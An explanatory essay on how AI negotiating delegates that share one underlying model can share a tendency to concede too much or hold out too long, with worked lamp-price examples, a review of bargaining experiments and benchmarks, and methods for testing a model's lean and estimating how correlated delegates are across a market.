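# Correlated bargaining failures among AI delegates that run the same model

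## Two bargaining errors and one shared model

In bargaining, two parties who would both gain from a deal settle how to divide the gain. People have long delegated some of their bargaining to estate agents, brokers and purchasing departments, and they are now beginning to delegate it to AI agents, which are programs that read messages and make and accept offers without asking a person first. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist's agent, Meta's Muse, found a cheaper internet plan and offered to phone the provider to negotiate a lower bill. The software firm Pactum says its system negotiated with 2,000 of Walmart's suppliers at the same time and saved the retailer 3% on average, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025)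 describes a progression from tools that only advise, to systems that adjust prices within set limits, to systems that close deals alone. Walmart already lets AI agree on replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval.

A delegate is an agent that bargains on behalf of a person or firm, called the principal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues write in *The Coasean Singularity?* that a principal may use a delegate because the agent's time costs less than the principal's, because the agent is better at the task, or because the principal wants to stay anonymous.

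A delegate can fail its principal by conceding too easily or by holding out too long. A model's lean is its tendency to concede or to hold out, whatever the principal's situation. A human negotiator with a bad lean harms one employer, but thousands of delegates running on one model bring the same lean to thousands of negotiations at once. It then matters a good deal which of the two errors they share.

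### A sale worth $20

Suppose a seller will accept no less than $40 for a lamp, and a buyer will pay no more than $60. These limits are their reservation prices. Any price in between leaves both better off. The $20 difference is the surplus, and the price determines only how they split it. At $50, each gains $10.

The buyer and seller both send delegates. A soft delegate concedes more than the situation requires. A tough delegate holds out for more than half of the surplus, here $15, even when the other side does the same. The table gives the seller's gain first and the buyer's second.

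| | Buyer's delegate is soft | Buyer's delegate is tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's delegate is soft** | $10, $10 (price $50) | $5, $15 (price $45) |
| **Seller's delegate is tough** | $15, $5 (price $55) | $0, $0 (no deal) |

Two soft delegates split the surplus evenly because neither pushes for more, so the flaw stays hidden until one of them meets a tough delegate. Then the soft side keeps only $5. This is exploitation, a deal in which one side takes much more than half of the surplus because the other is soft. It moves money from one principal to the other without reducing the total. When both delegates are tough, the seller's insists on at least $55 and the buyer's on at most $45. Together they demand $30 of a $20 surplus, so no price satisfies both and the lamp goes unsold. The result is an impasse, which means that there is no deal although one would have benefited both sides, and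 the whole surplus is lost.

A naive delegate is worse than a soft one, because it accepts deals that are worse than no deal or believes whatever the other side says. If the seller's delegate lets the lamp go for $38, she loses $2 and the buyer gains $22, so the low price has still only moved money between them. But a naive delegate can also close a sale that should never happen. If the lamp had cost her $70 and the buyer's delegate had paid $71 for it, he would have lost $11 and she would have gained $1, leaving the pair $10 poorer. The rule that softness only moves money therefore holds only when the sale has a surplus to divide.

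Experiments have produced both kinds of failure. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) describes a study of simulated consumer markets in which some agents failed to agree although their interests overlapped, and some ignored users' budgets. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between large language models (LLMs). The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6%, and the strongest in none. This kind of naivety seems to be mainly a problem with weak models, at least when the prompt supplies the payoff formulas, as it did in these experiments.

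The payoff table also gives each principal a reason to want the only tough delegate. Toughness pays $15 instead of $10 against a soft opponent, and softness pays $5 instead of nothing against a tough one. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, connect this with the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that sending a delegate with different incentives can be an advantage. A principal often wants one who is less desperate to reach agreement. Human negotiators have a limited range of temperaments, but a principal can in theory choose an AI delegate's preferences freely, and Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" that destroys surplus.

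It is less clear how freely principals can choose in practice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded employees' belongings in an office marketplace. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sale prices after Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave those instructions. But Liang and Xu shifted the division of surplus a great deal by changing the level of patience specified in the agent's prompt.

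### One model behind many delegates

Few organisations can afford to train a leading model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) therefore predicts that many agents will run on a small number of similar models and share biases and failure modes. A model monoculture is a market in which most delegates run on one model or a few similar ones. The term adapts "algorithmic monoculture", which Kleinberg and Raghavan use in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a whole field of one crop.

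Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a monoculture can do harm even before anything goes wrong, contrary to what the farming comparison suggests. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives every customer the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluator would have provided an independent ranking, which can be worth more than the algorithm's extra accuracy.

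They prove, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, that for any level of human accuracy there is some higher level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet at that level, both firms would do better on average if both used human evaluators.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) answered the open question of how large the loss can be (this is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 author is Jon). When every firm chooses its source of advice selfishly, the total value of the people hired is still at least half of the best achievable. This guarantee requires, roughly, that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources can violate this condition without limit, the loss is unbounded.

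Both results concern screening decisions, in which firms pick from a pool and candidates accept whatever offer they get, rather than bargaining. The harm in the lamp example comes from how two delegates' demands combine, and the hiring model has no such interaction. The guarantee of one half does not carry over to bargaining, because two tough copies lose the whole surplus. The more general lesson does seem to carry over: a shared model can be a sensible choice for each user and a poor one for all of them together, even without a shock or malfunction.

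### Why shared errors do not cancel

Hadfield and Koh describe when a market can absorb mistakes by AI agents that shop for people. An agent that buys the wrong goods hurts the person it shops for, and its mistake could also pull prices away from what people want. Hadfield and Koh argue that mistakes don't distort prices if the market is large, so that each consumer has little effect on prices, and if the mistakes are "zero-mean and independent of each other". Some agents then buy too much while others buy too little, and prices barely change. If either condition fails, prices may stop reliably reflecting what people want.

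Both parts of the second condition may fail when delegates run the same model and that model tends to concede too much. The tendency keeps their mistakes from averaging to zero, and sharing a model keeps those mistakes from being independent.

Suppose 10,000 such lamps are sold, and each price misses $50 by $5, with an equal chance of being too high or too low. If the misses are independent, the average price will typically be within about five cents of $50. If one shared model causes all of them, every lamp sells for $45 or every lamp sells for $55, and the average is off by the full $5. Even when the misses are independent, they cancel only in the average, and a seller who got $45 is still $5 short.

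Most real cases will lie between these two. The sharing coefficient, the correlation between the leans of two delegates drawn at random from the market, runs from 0 to 1 and locates a market on that range. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a standard formula for the effect of correlation. If *N* agents make errors with pairwise correlation ρ, they are worth only

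*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. In their simulated prediction markets, where agents bet on the answers to questions, agents running the same model had a correlation of about 0.70. Ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. At the same correlation, the average of the 10,000 lamp prices would typically miss by about $4.18 instead of five cents.

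The 0.70 figure should not be generalized far, because it comes from small models answering two-choice quiz questions and measures the correlation between wrong answers, not between bargaining tendencies. Running the same model also does not guarantee similar outcomes. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites an experimental marketplace in which people wrote prompts for their own agents, and the results varied more than those between human negotiators.

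### Three arrangements

What a shared lean does also depends on where the copies sit.

Buyers and sellers may all use the same model, so that every delegate bargains with a copy of itself. Researchers call this self-play when they set it up deliberately as a test. If the copies behave the same way as buyer and as seller, only two of the outcomes in the payoff table are possible. If the model is soft, every pair splits the surplus evenly, and if it is tough, no pair reaches a deal. If a separate coin toss made each delegate soft or tough, a quarter of negotiations would end in impasse and half in exploitation. With a single toss for the whole market, exploitation disappears, but the chance that any given negotiation ends in impasse rises to a half, and when one fails, they all do.

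However, copies of a model do not always behave the same way as buyer and seller. In Liang and Xu's self-play runs, the buyer took 70% of the surplus on average when both sides ran Alibaba's Qwen models and 40% when both ran OpenAI's. With those shares, the lamp would sell for $46 and $52, respectively.

It is also unclear how hard an impasse between copies would be to break. One copy would have to give way while the other did not, and some evidence suggests that copies are bad at doing different things. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, rewarded pairs of players for naming different answers to an open question, such as a letter or a city. Copies of one model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for humans. But those players did not have distinct roles, as a buyer and a seller do. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining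 in LLM Negotiators* (2026) provides evidence in the other direction, since models other than gpt-4o-mini generally closed more deals against opponents from their own series.

The shared model may instead negotiate for only one side, against people or a mixture of other systems, as Pactum's does with Walmart's suppliers. If the sellers share a soft model, every buyer who presses can take advantage of it. Each sale at $45 gives the seller $5 less than an even split would, so 2,000 such sales shift $10,000 from sellers to buyers. Buyers have good reason to look for the weakness, since a tactic that works on one copy should work on the rest. Shahidi and colleagues expect the incentive to exploit agents' decision rules to grow as agents become more common. If the sellers' shared model is tough, buyers who give way gain $5 and the others don't get a lamp.

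Copies may instead fill most of both sides of the market, alongside a few outliers, which are bargainers that don't run the shared model and behave differently. Outliers hurt the copies they meet if the shared model is soft, and help them if it is tough. In a soft market, a tough outlier earns $15 per deal, and each copy it meets gets $5 instead of $10. In a tough market, copies earn nothing from one another because their deals fail, but a soft outlier makes deals with them, earning $5 per deal while the copy gets $15.

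Experiments with mixed populations mostly vary the agents' capability rather than their lean. Anthropic ran two versions of its marketplace in which each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 per sale from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) likewise found that users of less capable agents lost money to stronger agents in simulated consumer markets.

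### Evidence from real markets

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments and simulations. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval rules and human sign-offs used in real procurement. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) studies a simulated market in which every participant is an AI agent. Project Deal was closer to a real market. Its agents struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, for belongings that the owners then exchanged. But the participants were 69 volunteers from one company with $100 each, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive.

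Nobody appears to have documented a real market in which a shared bargaining tendency caused widespread exploitation or impasse. The closest field cases involve pricing and trading rather than negotiation. Hadfield and Koh cite real-world evidence of pricing algorithms colluding on prices above the competitive level, and Ballestero and colleagues cite field evidence of monoculture in cryptocurrency markets.

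Financial regulators still describe harm from AI agents as a potential risk. In April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms had not yet deployed agents in ways that threaten the financial system, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. The Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden later warned that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility, The Business Times reported in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. In its November assessment, the committee was still discussing the potential effects of such agents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

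The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, because these failures would be hard to see. Firms seldom publish negotiated prices, and an impasse leaves no transaction to examine. In Project Deal, the people with weaker agents got worse deals and, according to their survey answers, did not notice.

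## Testing which way a model leans

A firm can learn which way a model leans before deploying it by having it bargain many times under conditions the firm controls. A single negotiation proves little, because a delegate that sells the lamp for $45 may have conceded too early or may have met a buyer who would never have paid more. To tell which, the tester has to know what the other side would have accepted. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on this principle, and the procedure below is largely adapted from it.

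### The procedure

The tester first sets both sides' reservation prices and shows the model only its own. The cases must include some with a surplus and some without. The lamp with a seller's limit of $40 and a buyer's limit of $60 tests whether the model closes worthwhile deals. Raising the seller's limit to $70 tests whether it refuses bad ones. The size of the gap between the limits should also vary, since a case where the seller's limit is a dollar above the buyer's looks much like one with a dollar of surplus. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) used 600 product listings, 400 with a surplus and 200 without. Every model should bargain over the same cases, because otherwise chance differences between the cases may look like a difference in lean.

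The model then bargains each case as buyer and as seller, sometimes making the first offer and sometimes responding. Testing only one role can miss most of a lean. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, swapping the seller's model changed the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points against a GPT-3.5 buyer, while swapping the buyer's model changed it by at most 2.6 points against a GPT-3.5 seller. Zhang and colleagues balanced roles and first offers across 1,800 negotiations per model, enough to estimate a model's share of the surplus to within about 1.5 percentage points.

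The opponents should be scripts, meaning programs that make and accept offers by a fixed rule. If a model does badly against another language model, the tester can't tell whether it bargained badly or its opponent bargained well. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a scripted seller lowers its price each round by a fraction λ of the distance to its reservation price, plus some random noise:

next price = last price − λ × (last price − reservation price)

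A script that opens at $80 for the lamp, with a limit of $40 and λ at 30%, next lowers its price to $68, then $59.60, then $53.72. With λ at 1%, its price is still above $78 after four concessions. A language model puts these offers into words but does not influence the prices.

To find a model's lean, the tester needs one script that concedes quickly, one that insists on an even split, and one that holds out for $15 of the $20. The hold-out script should come in two versions. One never moves, so the model can get at most $5 from it, and accepting that in the end is sensible. The other bluffs, and settles for an even split if the model is still refusing after, say, five rounds. Without the bluffing version, the tester would struggle to tell a model that gives in too early from one that gives in because it has to.

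Because the tester knows the rule, they can also calculate what a perfect bargainer would have won, which is a better yardstick than half of the surplus. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer in Zhang and colleagues' main test, won 69% of the available surplus. That is more than half, but only about 76% of what the best strategy against those scripts would have won.

For each negotiation the tester records four things: whether a deal closed, how the surplus was split, whether either side would have been better off without the deal, and how many rounds it took. If the seller's limit is *s*, the buyer's is *b* and the price is *p*, then the seller's share is

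(*p* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*)

and the buyer gets the rest. At $45 the lamp's seller has 25%. Deal rates and shares should stay separate, because an average that counts failed deals as zero mixes them together. Zhang and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini an overall score of 19%, which combines a deal rate of 52% with a 36% share in the deals it closed. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of its deals and took 52%.

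Offers need their own format because a message like "I could perhaps do $50" may or may not be an offer. Bergemann and colleagues had models submit binding offers through a function separate from the chat. Liang and Xu had another language model extract the terms from the conversation. This mostly worked, but in four contracts GPT-4o-mini had quoted a price per unit instead of the total payment.

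The tester should also give the model the prompt that the delegate will have in real use. According to Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which Claude agents traded employees' books, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But in Liang and Xu's experiments, the level of patience written into the prompt explained 90% of the variation in the split that their design could account for. A lean measured with one prompt may therefore not hold with another. Chat also affects outcomes. All 13 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested won less, by as much as six percentage points, when the opponent's messages gave real clues about its attitude. Friendly messages led them to concede too much.

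### The pattern behind each lean

A sound delegate makes deals worth having, refuses the rest, and concedes only as much as the other side's behaviour forces it to. The table shows what the lamp's seller would gain from each kind of delegate in an idealised test.

| Seller's delegate | Buyer concedes | Buyer insists on an even split | Buyer bluffs, then splits evenly | Buyer never pays over $45 | Lamp cost $70, buyer's limit is $60 |
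|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soft** | $10 | $10 | $5 | $5, at once | no deal |
| **Naive** | $10 | $10 | $5 | $5, at once | −$10 or worse |
| **Tough** | $15 | $0 | $0 | $0 | no deal |
| **Sound** | $10 to $15 | $10 | $10 | $5, after holding out | no deal |

The soft delegate reaches a deal quickly in every case and gets worse terms only against opponents who press. The naive delegate can be told apart from the soft one only in cases with no surplus. The tough delegate does best against opponents who concede and fails against all others. Real models behave less consistently, and some published results don't fit these patterns neatly.

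*The Automated but Risky Game* found softness in buyers with larger budgets, which bargained less. It tested nine OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen models, each as buyer and as seller against every model, across 50 products that included electronics, vehicles and real estate. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the seller's wholesale cost, and negotiations stopped after 30 rounds. Buyers with larger budgets tended to accept the seller's price once it fell within the budget, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the least successful budget level than at the most successful. The seller could not see the budget, and the buyer was told to get the lowest possible price, so a larger budget was no reason to stop early. A tester can look for this by raising the model's limit while keeping the script the same.

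The same study found naive behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget at a rate of 11.8% and sold below cost at a rate of 7.9%, which rose to almost 18.5% when the buyer's budget was lower than the seller's cost. Some buyers with a budget above the retail price paid more than retail, often after revealing the budget. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its budget was $500.

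The clearest case of toughness comes from a tournament organised by MIT researchers, in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. One entry, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. According to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, and it claimed little value for itself.

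However, a low deal rate alone does not show that a model is tough. In December 2026 Yale publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The announcement did not name the models, but the numbers match the April paper by Bergemann and colleagues, most of whom work at Yale. They ran DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3 in all 25 pairings of buyer and seller over the 600 listings, limiting each negotiation to ten rounds.

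The most successful model in their tournament opened far above its cost and then conceded in measured steps. It had the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. The model that conceded most readily had the lowest share as a buyer, as expected of a soft bargainer, but it also closed the fewest deals in that role. One plausible reason is that a buyer who jumps from $45 to $58 in two rounds leads the seller to expect another jump but has only $2 left to concede. The tester needs the whole sequence of offers to tell a tough model, which barely moves from its opening price, from an overeager one, which runs out of room to concede.

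Similarly, long negotiations point to toughness only if they also tend to fail. In Liang and Xu's tests, GPT-5.2 sellers negotiated with GPT-5-mini buyers for an average of 2.46 rounds and earned $931 per contract. GPT-5-mini sellers negotiated with GPT-5.2 buyers for an average of 2.03 rounds and earned $680. All of these negotiations ended in a deal, so the GPT-5.2 sellers lost no sales by holding out longer.

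### Why self-play misleads

Self-play is easy to run because it needs no scripts and no second model, but it doesn't show whether a model is soft. Two soft copies gain $10 each from the lamp, and so do two sound ones. Soft and sound sellers get different results when the buyer is a bluffer.

More rules would not fix this, because the two shares of a surplus always add up to one. If the buyer's copy wins 70%, the seller's copy wins 30%, and the model averages 50% over both roles. It would average 50% whichever way it leaned, as long as it closed the deal. Self-play can still reveal impasse, delay, loss-making deals and a difference between the roles, but not how the model would fare against a different opponent.

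Liang and Xu's experiment shows the problem by having three leading models bargain with copies of themselves and with one another. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus, with the self-play results on the diagonal. The figure for GPT-5.2 selling to Qwen3-Max is calculated from the difference they report between that pairing and the same pairing with the roles reversed.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
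|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| **Gemini-3-Pro sells** | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| **Qwen3-Max sells** | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Self-play alone can't show whether Qwen3-Max is a strong buyer, a weak seller, or both, so it has to be tested against a fixed opponent. When Gemini-3-Pro sells, Qwen3-Max wins 18 points more as the buyer than GPT-5.2 does. When Gemini-3-Pro buys, Qwen3-Max keeps only 21% as the seller, while GPT-5.2 keeps 46%. Compared with GPT-5.2, then, Qwen3-Max is better at buying but worse at selling by a larger margin, and a firm that used it to sell would be deploying a soft delegate.

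Gemini-3-Pro's results against its own copies are misleading in the other direction. The copies split the surplus almost evenly, but against the other two models Gemini-3-Pro won 57% on average over both roles, compared with 49% for GPT-5.2 and 44% for Qwen3-Max. Liang and Xu attribute this partly to its opening offers, which claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus. The advantage cancels out when it bargains with a copy that opens the same way.

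Deal rates can mislead too. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025) had three GPT and two Gemini models bargain over consumer goods in several kinds of market, including monopolies and markets where the seller had a bad reputation. Apart from gpt-4o-mini, the models generally closed more deals with opponents from their own series. GPT-4o did so in four of five markets. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* reports the same pattern, and the two papers should probably count as one piece of evidence. A series contains different models, so these results don't directly measure how exact copies bargain with each other. If the pattern does hold for copies, a model that rarely reaches an impasse in self-play may reach one more often in a mixed market.

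### Which error is more common

The studies' results differ. Liang and Xu give the fullest account because they compare negotiations with a theoretical equilibrium. In their summer 2026 paper, a seller and a buyer negotiate the quantity and total payment for a supply contract, and only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. In the equilibrium, each side does the best it can given its beliefs about the other, and revises those beliefs as offers arrive. On average, rational parties would settle after 1.25 rounds, while nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took 2.98 rounds in self-play.

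This comparison separates the value that delegates create, the value that one transfers to the other, and the value that they destroy. The models created 95.4% of the possible surplus. Of the missing 4.6 percentage points, poor contract terms accounted for 2.9, failed negotiations for 1.1 and loss-making contracts for 0.6. Delay could destroy far more, as the models realised only 66% of the surplus under the waiting costs specified in the prompts, compared with 96% in equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, because a round between AI agents takes seconds and may cost a real firm almost nothing.

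Transfers were large as well. When the seller could wait and the buyer could not, the equilibrium gave the buyer about 13% of the surplus, but the models gave the buyer 40%. When their positions were reversed, the buyer should have received about 91% but got 71%. All nine models pulled the outcome towards an even split. Such a delegate would get a principal in a strong position less than the equilibrium share, and one in a weak position more. A test in which both sides are equally strong would not detect this pull.

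Failed negotiations were much more common in Oh and colleagues' markets. The share that ended in a deal ranged from 69.6% with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the buyer to 88.5% with GPT-3.5, while Liang and Xu's models agreed 98.9% of the time. Older models and harder market conditions could both contribute to the gap. *The Automated but Risky Game* also reports deadlocks, in which the agents reached the 30-round limit without a decision. But these were especially common among weaker buyers with low budgets, and at the lowest budget there was no surplus to lose. A buyer that keeps haggling there instead of walking away wastes computing time, but this is not an impasse.

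Bergemann and colleagues found more problems with concession than with refusal, but few loss-making deals. The rate of such deals was below 1% where a deal was possible. Among sellers in cases with no surplus, it ranged from 0% for o3 to 2.3% for GPT-4.1. The prompts told the models to check every offer against the limit, which probably helped keep these rates low.

On balance, capable models with ordinary instructions seem to err more often by being too soft than by being too tough. Apart from GPT-4o-mini, every language model in Zhang and colleagues' tests closed at least 93% of the possible deals, so most of the surplus they missed went to the other side.

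The low rate of impasse is less convincing, because the opponents in these tests also made concessions. Zhang and colleagues' scripts keep conceding and walk away only from offers worse than their own limit. Liang and Xu's models drift towards the middle. Neither test covers the case where both principals tell their delegates to hold out, and what happened with "The Art of the Deal" suggests that such instructions can change the outcome.

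### Carrying results over to newer models

The findings on naivety have gone out of date fastest. In Liang and Xu's self-play tests, GPT-4o-mini was involved in loss-making contracts in 36.2% of negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. These were the only two models without a reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem before answering. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which has one, had a rate of 2.9%. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested mostly newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model faced 600 cases with no viable deal, and only Qwen3.6-Plus agreed to a deal, in one case (0.17%).

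Differences in how the surplus is split have lasted better. Among models that closed at least 97% of possible deals, the share of surplus still ranged from 52% to 69%. Each model also kept much the same style whether the script was candid, erratic or hostile, and the ranking changed little when the prices came from an Amazon catalogue instead of a random generator. Liang and Xu expect differences between providers to last, but the exact shares and rankings to change with each update. They say their design supports this prediction but does not verify it.

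How a model seems to bargain can depend heavily on the kind of deal. GPT-4o-mini accepted many loss-making supply contracts, where a buyer has to estimate profit under uncertain demand, and so looked naive. But it looked rather tough in *The Automated but Risky Game*, where it had the lowest rate of budget breaches, the highest profit per sale and a low deal rate. In Zhang and colleagues' price negotiations, it closed barely half of the possible deals and gained little from those it closed. A firm that wants to know how a model will bargain over supply contracts should therefore test it on supply contracts.

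A new version of a model can shift its lean in either direction. The average share of available surplus rose from 53% with GPT-5.4 to 61% with GPT-5.5, but fell from 69% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 66% with Claude Opus 4.7. If a provider replaces the model behind a delegate, the old test result may no longer apply, even if the principal's prompt has not changed.

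## Measuring how far delegates share a lean

A test of one delegate is a guide to others on the same model only if they bargain alike, and copies of a model can differ for several reasons. One lamp seller tells her delegate to hold out for a good price, while another wants his lamp gone by Friday. Their lowest acceptable prices may also differ, say $40 and $48. Even with identical prompts and limits, two runs can end at different prices, because language models generate text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. In Ballestero and colleagues' naming games, copies of a model matched each other less often at higher temperatures, but when the game rewarded different answers, they still matched more often than people did.

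Some of these differences don't come from lean. A delegate whose principal needs $48 should refuse $45, and that refusal isn't toughness. The tester therefore measures how many more dollars each delegate concedes than a sound delegate would in the same case. A principal's private facts may still affect this number, as with the buyers that bargained less when they had larger budgets.

### Splitting the variation

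To find out how much of the lean comes from the model, the tester needs several models and, for each one, many delegates with prompts written by real principals. All the delegates bargain over the same cases against the same scripts, and the tester records each delegate's average excess concession. These averages vary partly between models and partly among delegates that run the same model.

Suppose the leans of the models have a variance of 9, so that a typical model is about $3 away from the average one. Delegates on one model vary around that model's lean with a variance of 3, or about $1.73. Two delegates on the same model have only the model's part in common, so the correlation between their leans is that part divided by the total:

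9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75

Statisticians call this ratio the intraclass correlation. If principals' prompts differed more and the variance within a model rose to 9, the ratio would fall to 0.5. The prompts in the test should therefore be typical of the market. Many principals may keep the provider's default instructions. If so, a tester who recruits people keen on writing prompts will overestimate the variation within a model.

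The models' averages vary a little more than their true leans do, because each average depends on which delegates the tester included. If the variance among delegates of the same model is 3, testing 10 delegates per model adds 3/10 = 0.3 to the variance of the averages, so an observed variance of 9.3 implies a true variance of 9.

Testers also have to average out luck in single negotiations. If chance adds a variance of 12 to each negotiation's result, a tester who runs each delegate once will find a variance of 15 within each model and a correlation of 9/24, or about 0.38. With 40 negotiations per delegate, the chance variance shrinks to 0.3 and the correlation is 0.73, close to the true value. The 0.38 figure is still correct for single sale prices. But the shared variance is 9 in either case, which is the part that remains in the average price after thousands of sales.

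Running more negotiations can't compensate for testing only a few models. Liang and Xu tested three models from each of three providers in self-play. The buyer's average share ranged from 38% to 42% across OpenAI's models, from 44% to 54% across Google's and from 53% to 91% across Alibaba's. Self-play can't measure softness, but it can measure how far a model favours buyers over sellers, and the same method can split that variation between providers and models. The estimated correlation between two models from the same provider is about 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to nearly one. Even that interval assumes that models vary by the same amount within each provider, which they plainly don't.

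The coefficient also leaves out any error that all delegates make to the same degree. If every delegate conceded $5 too much, there would be no variation to measure, yet the average price would be off by $5. So the tester should report the average lean alongside the coefficient. The pull towards an even split that Liang and Xu found in all nine models is roughly this kind of error.

### From one model to a whole market

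Two delegates drawn at random from a market may run different models. If three models have market shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the chance that both delegates run the same one is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

Economists use the same sum, the Herfindahl index, to measure how concentrated an industry is. If the leans of different models are unrelated, two delegates' leans are related only when they run the same model, and the sharing coefficient is 0.38 × 0.75, or about 0.29.

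Different models may also lean alike, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data. Suppose their leans correlate at 0.4. Two delegates on different models then correlate at 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, since each delegate's prompt still adds variation of its own. Such pairs make up 62% of the total, so they add about 0.19 and raise the sharing coefficient to about 0.47. In general,

sharing coefficient = *w* × (*H* + (1 − *H*) × *r*)

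where *w* is the correlation between two delegates on the same model, *H* is the chance that two delegates run the same model, and *r* is the correlation between the leans of different models. The table keeps *w* at 0.75.

| Market | Different models unrelated (*r* = 0) | Different models alike (*r* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **One model** | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Three models (50%, 30%, 20%)** | 0.29 | 0.47 |
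| **Five models with equal shares** | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| **Twenty models with equal shares** | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Adding more models almost removes the problem if the models are unrelated, but if their leans correlate at 0.4, the coefficient can't fall below 0.30 however many there are. Thousands of delegates are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones at a coefficient of 0.29, and about 2.1 at 0.47, by the formula for correlated errors given earlier.

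Of the three inputs, *r* is the hardest to estimate. In a test on one kind of deal, anything the models have in common shifts all their averages equally, so it doesn't show up in the differences between them. The tester has to use many kinds of deal, such as used goods, rents and supply contracts, and check whether the models are too soft on the same ones. The tester should also use this wider set to estimate the variance between models, because an estimate from one kind of deal would omit the part they have in common.

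The measured correlation also depends on which pairs of delegates the tester counts. Suppose three models run 50%, 30% and 20% of the buyers' delegates and 20%, 30% and 50% of the sellers' delegates, respectively. Two buyers' delegates run the same model 38% of the time, but a buyer's delegate and a seller's delegate do so only 29% of the time. The gap is widest when only one side uses the shared model, as in Walmart's negotiations with its suppliers, because no delegate then bargains with a copy of itself. A single coefficient for the whole market would obscure this difference, so it is worth calculating one for delegates on the same side and another for delegates that bargain with each other.

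### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Researchers disagree about how much delegates running the same model vary. According to Liang and Xu, Imas and co-authors (2025) kept the model the same in the experimental marketplace mentioned earlier, varied the people who wrote the prompts, and found that outcomes reflected and amplified the differences between principals. Ballestero and colleagues cite the study as finding no evidence that bargaining through AI made outcomes more alike than bargaining between humans. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* takes the study to suggest that prompts are "carriers of human heterogeneity".

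Anthropic's Project Swap, published in September 2026, seems to show the reverse. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then went to a trading floor to swap the book with other people's agents. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports that 201 people took part, and that half of the agents were told to be ruthless while the other half were also told to make sure everyone left with a book. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

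Agents told to be ruthless did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, while upgrading from Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, to the more powerful Opus improved results by six times as much. If half of the agents ran each model and half were told to be ruthless, the model would contribute a variance of 0.0036 and the instructions 0.0001, so the model would explain 97% of the variation that these two factors produce. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that instructions also barely mattered in Project Deal.

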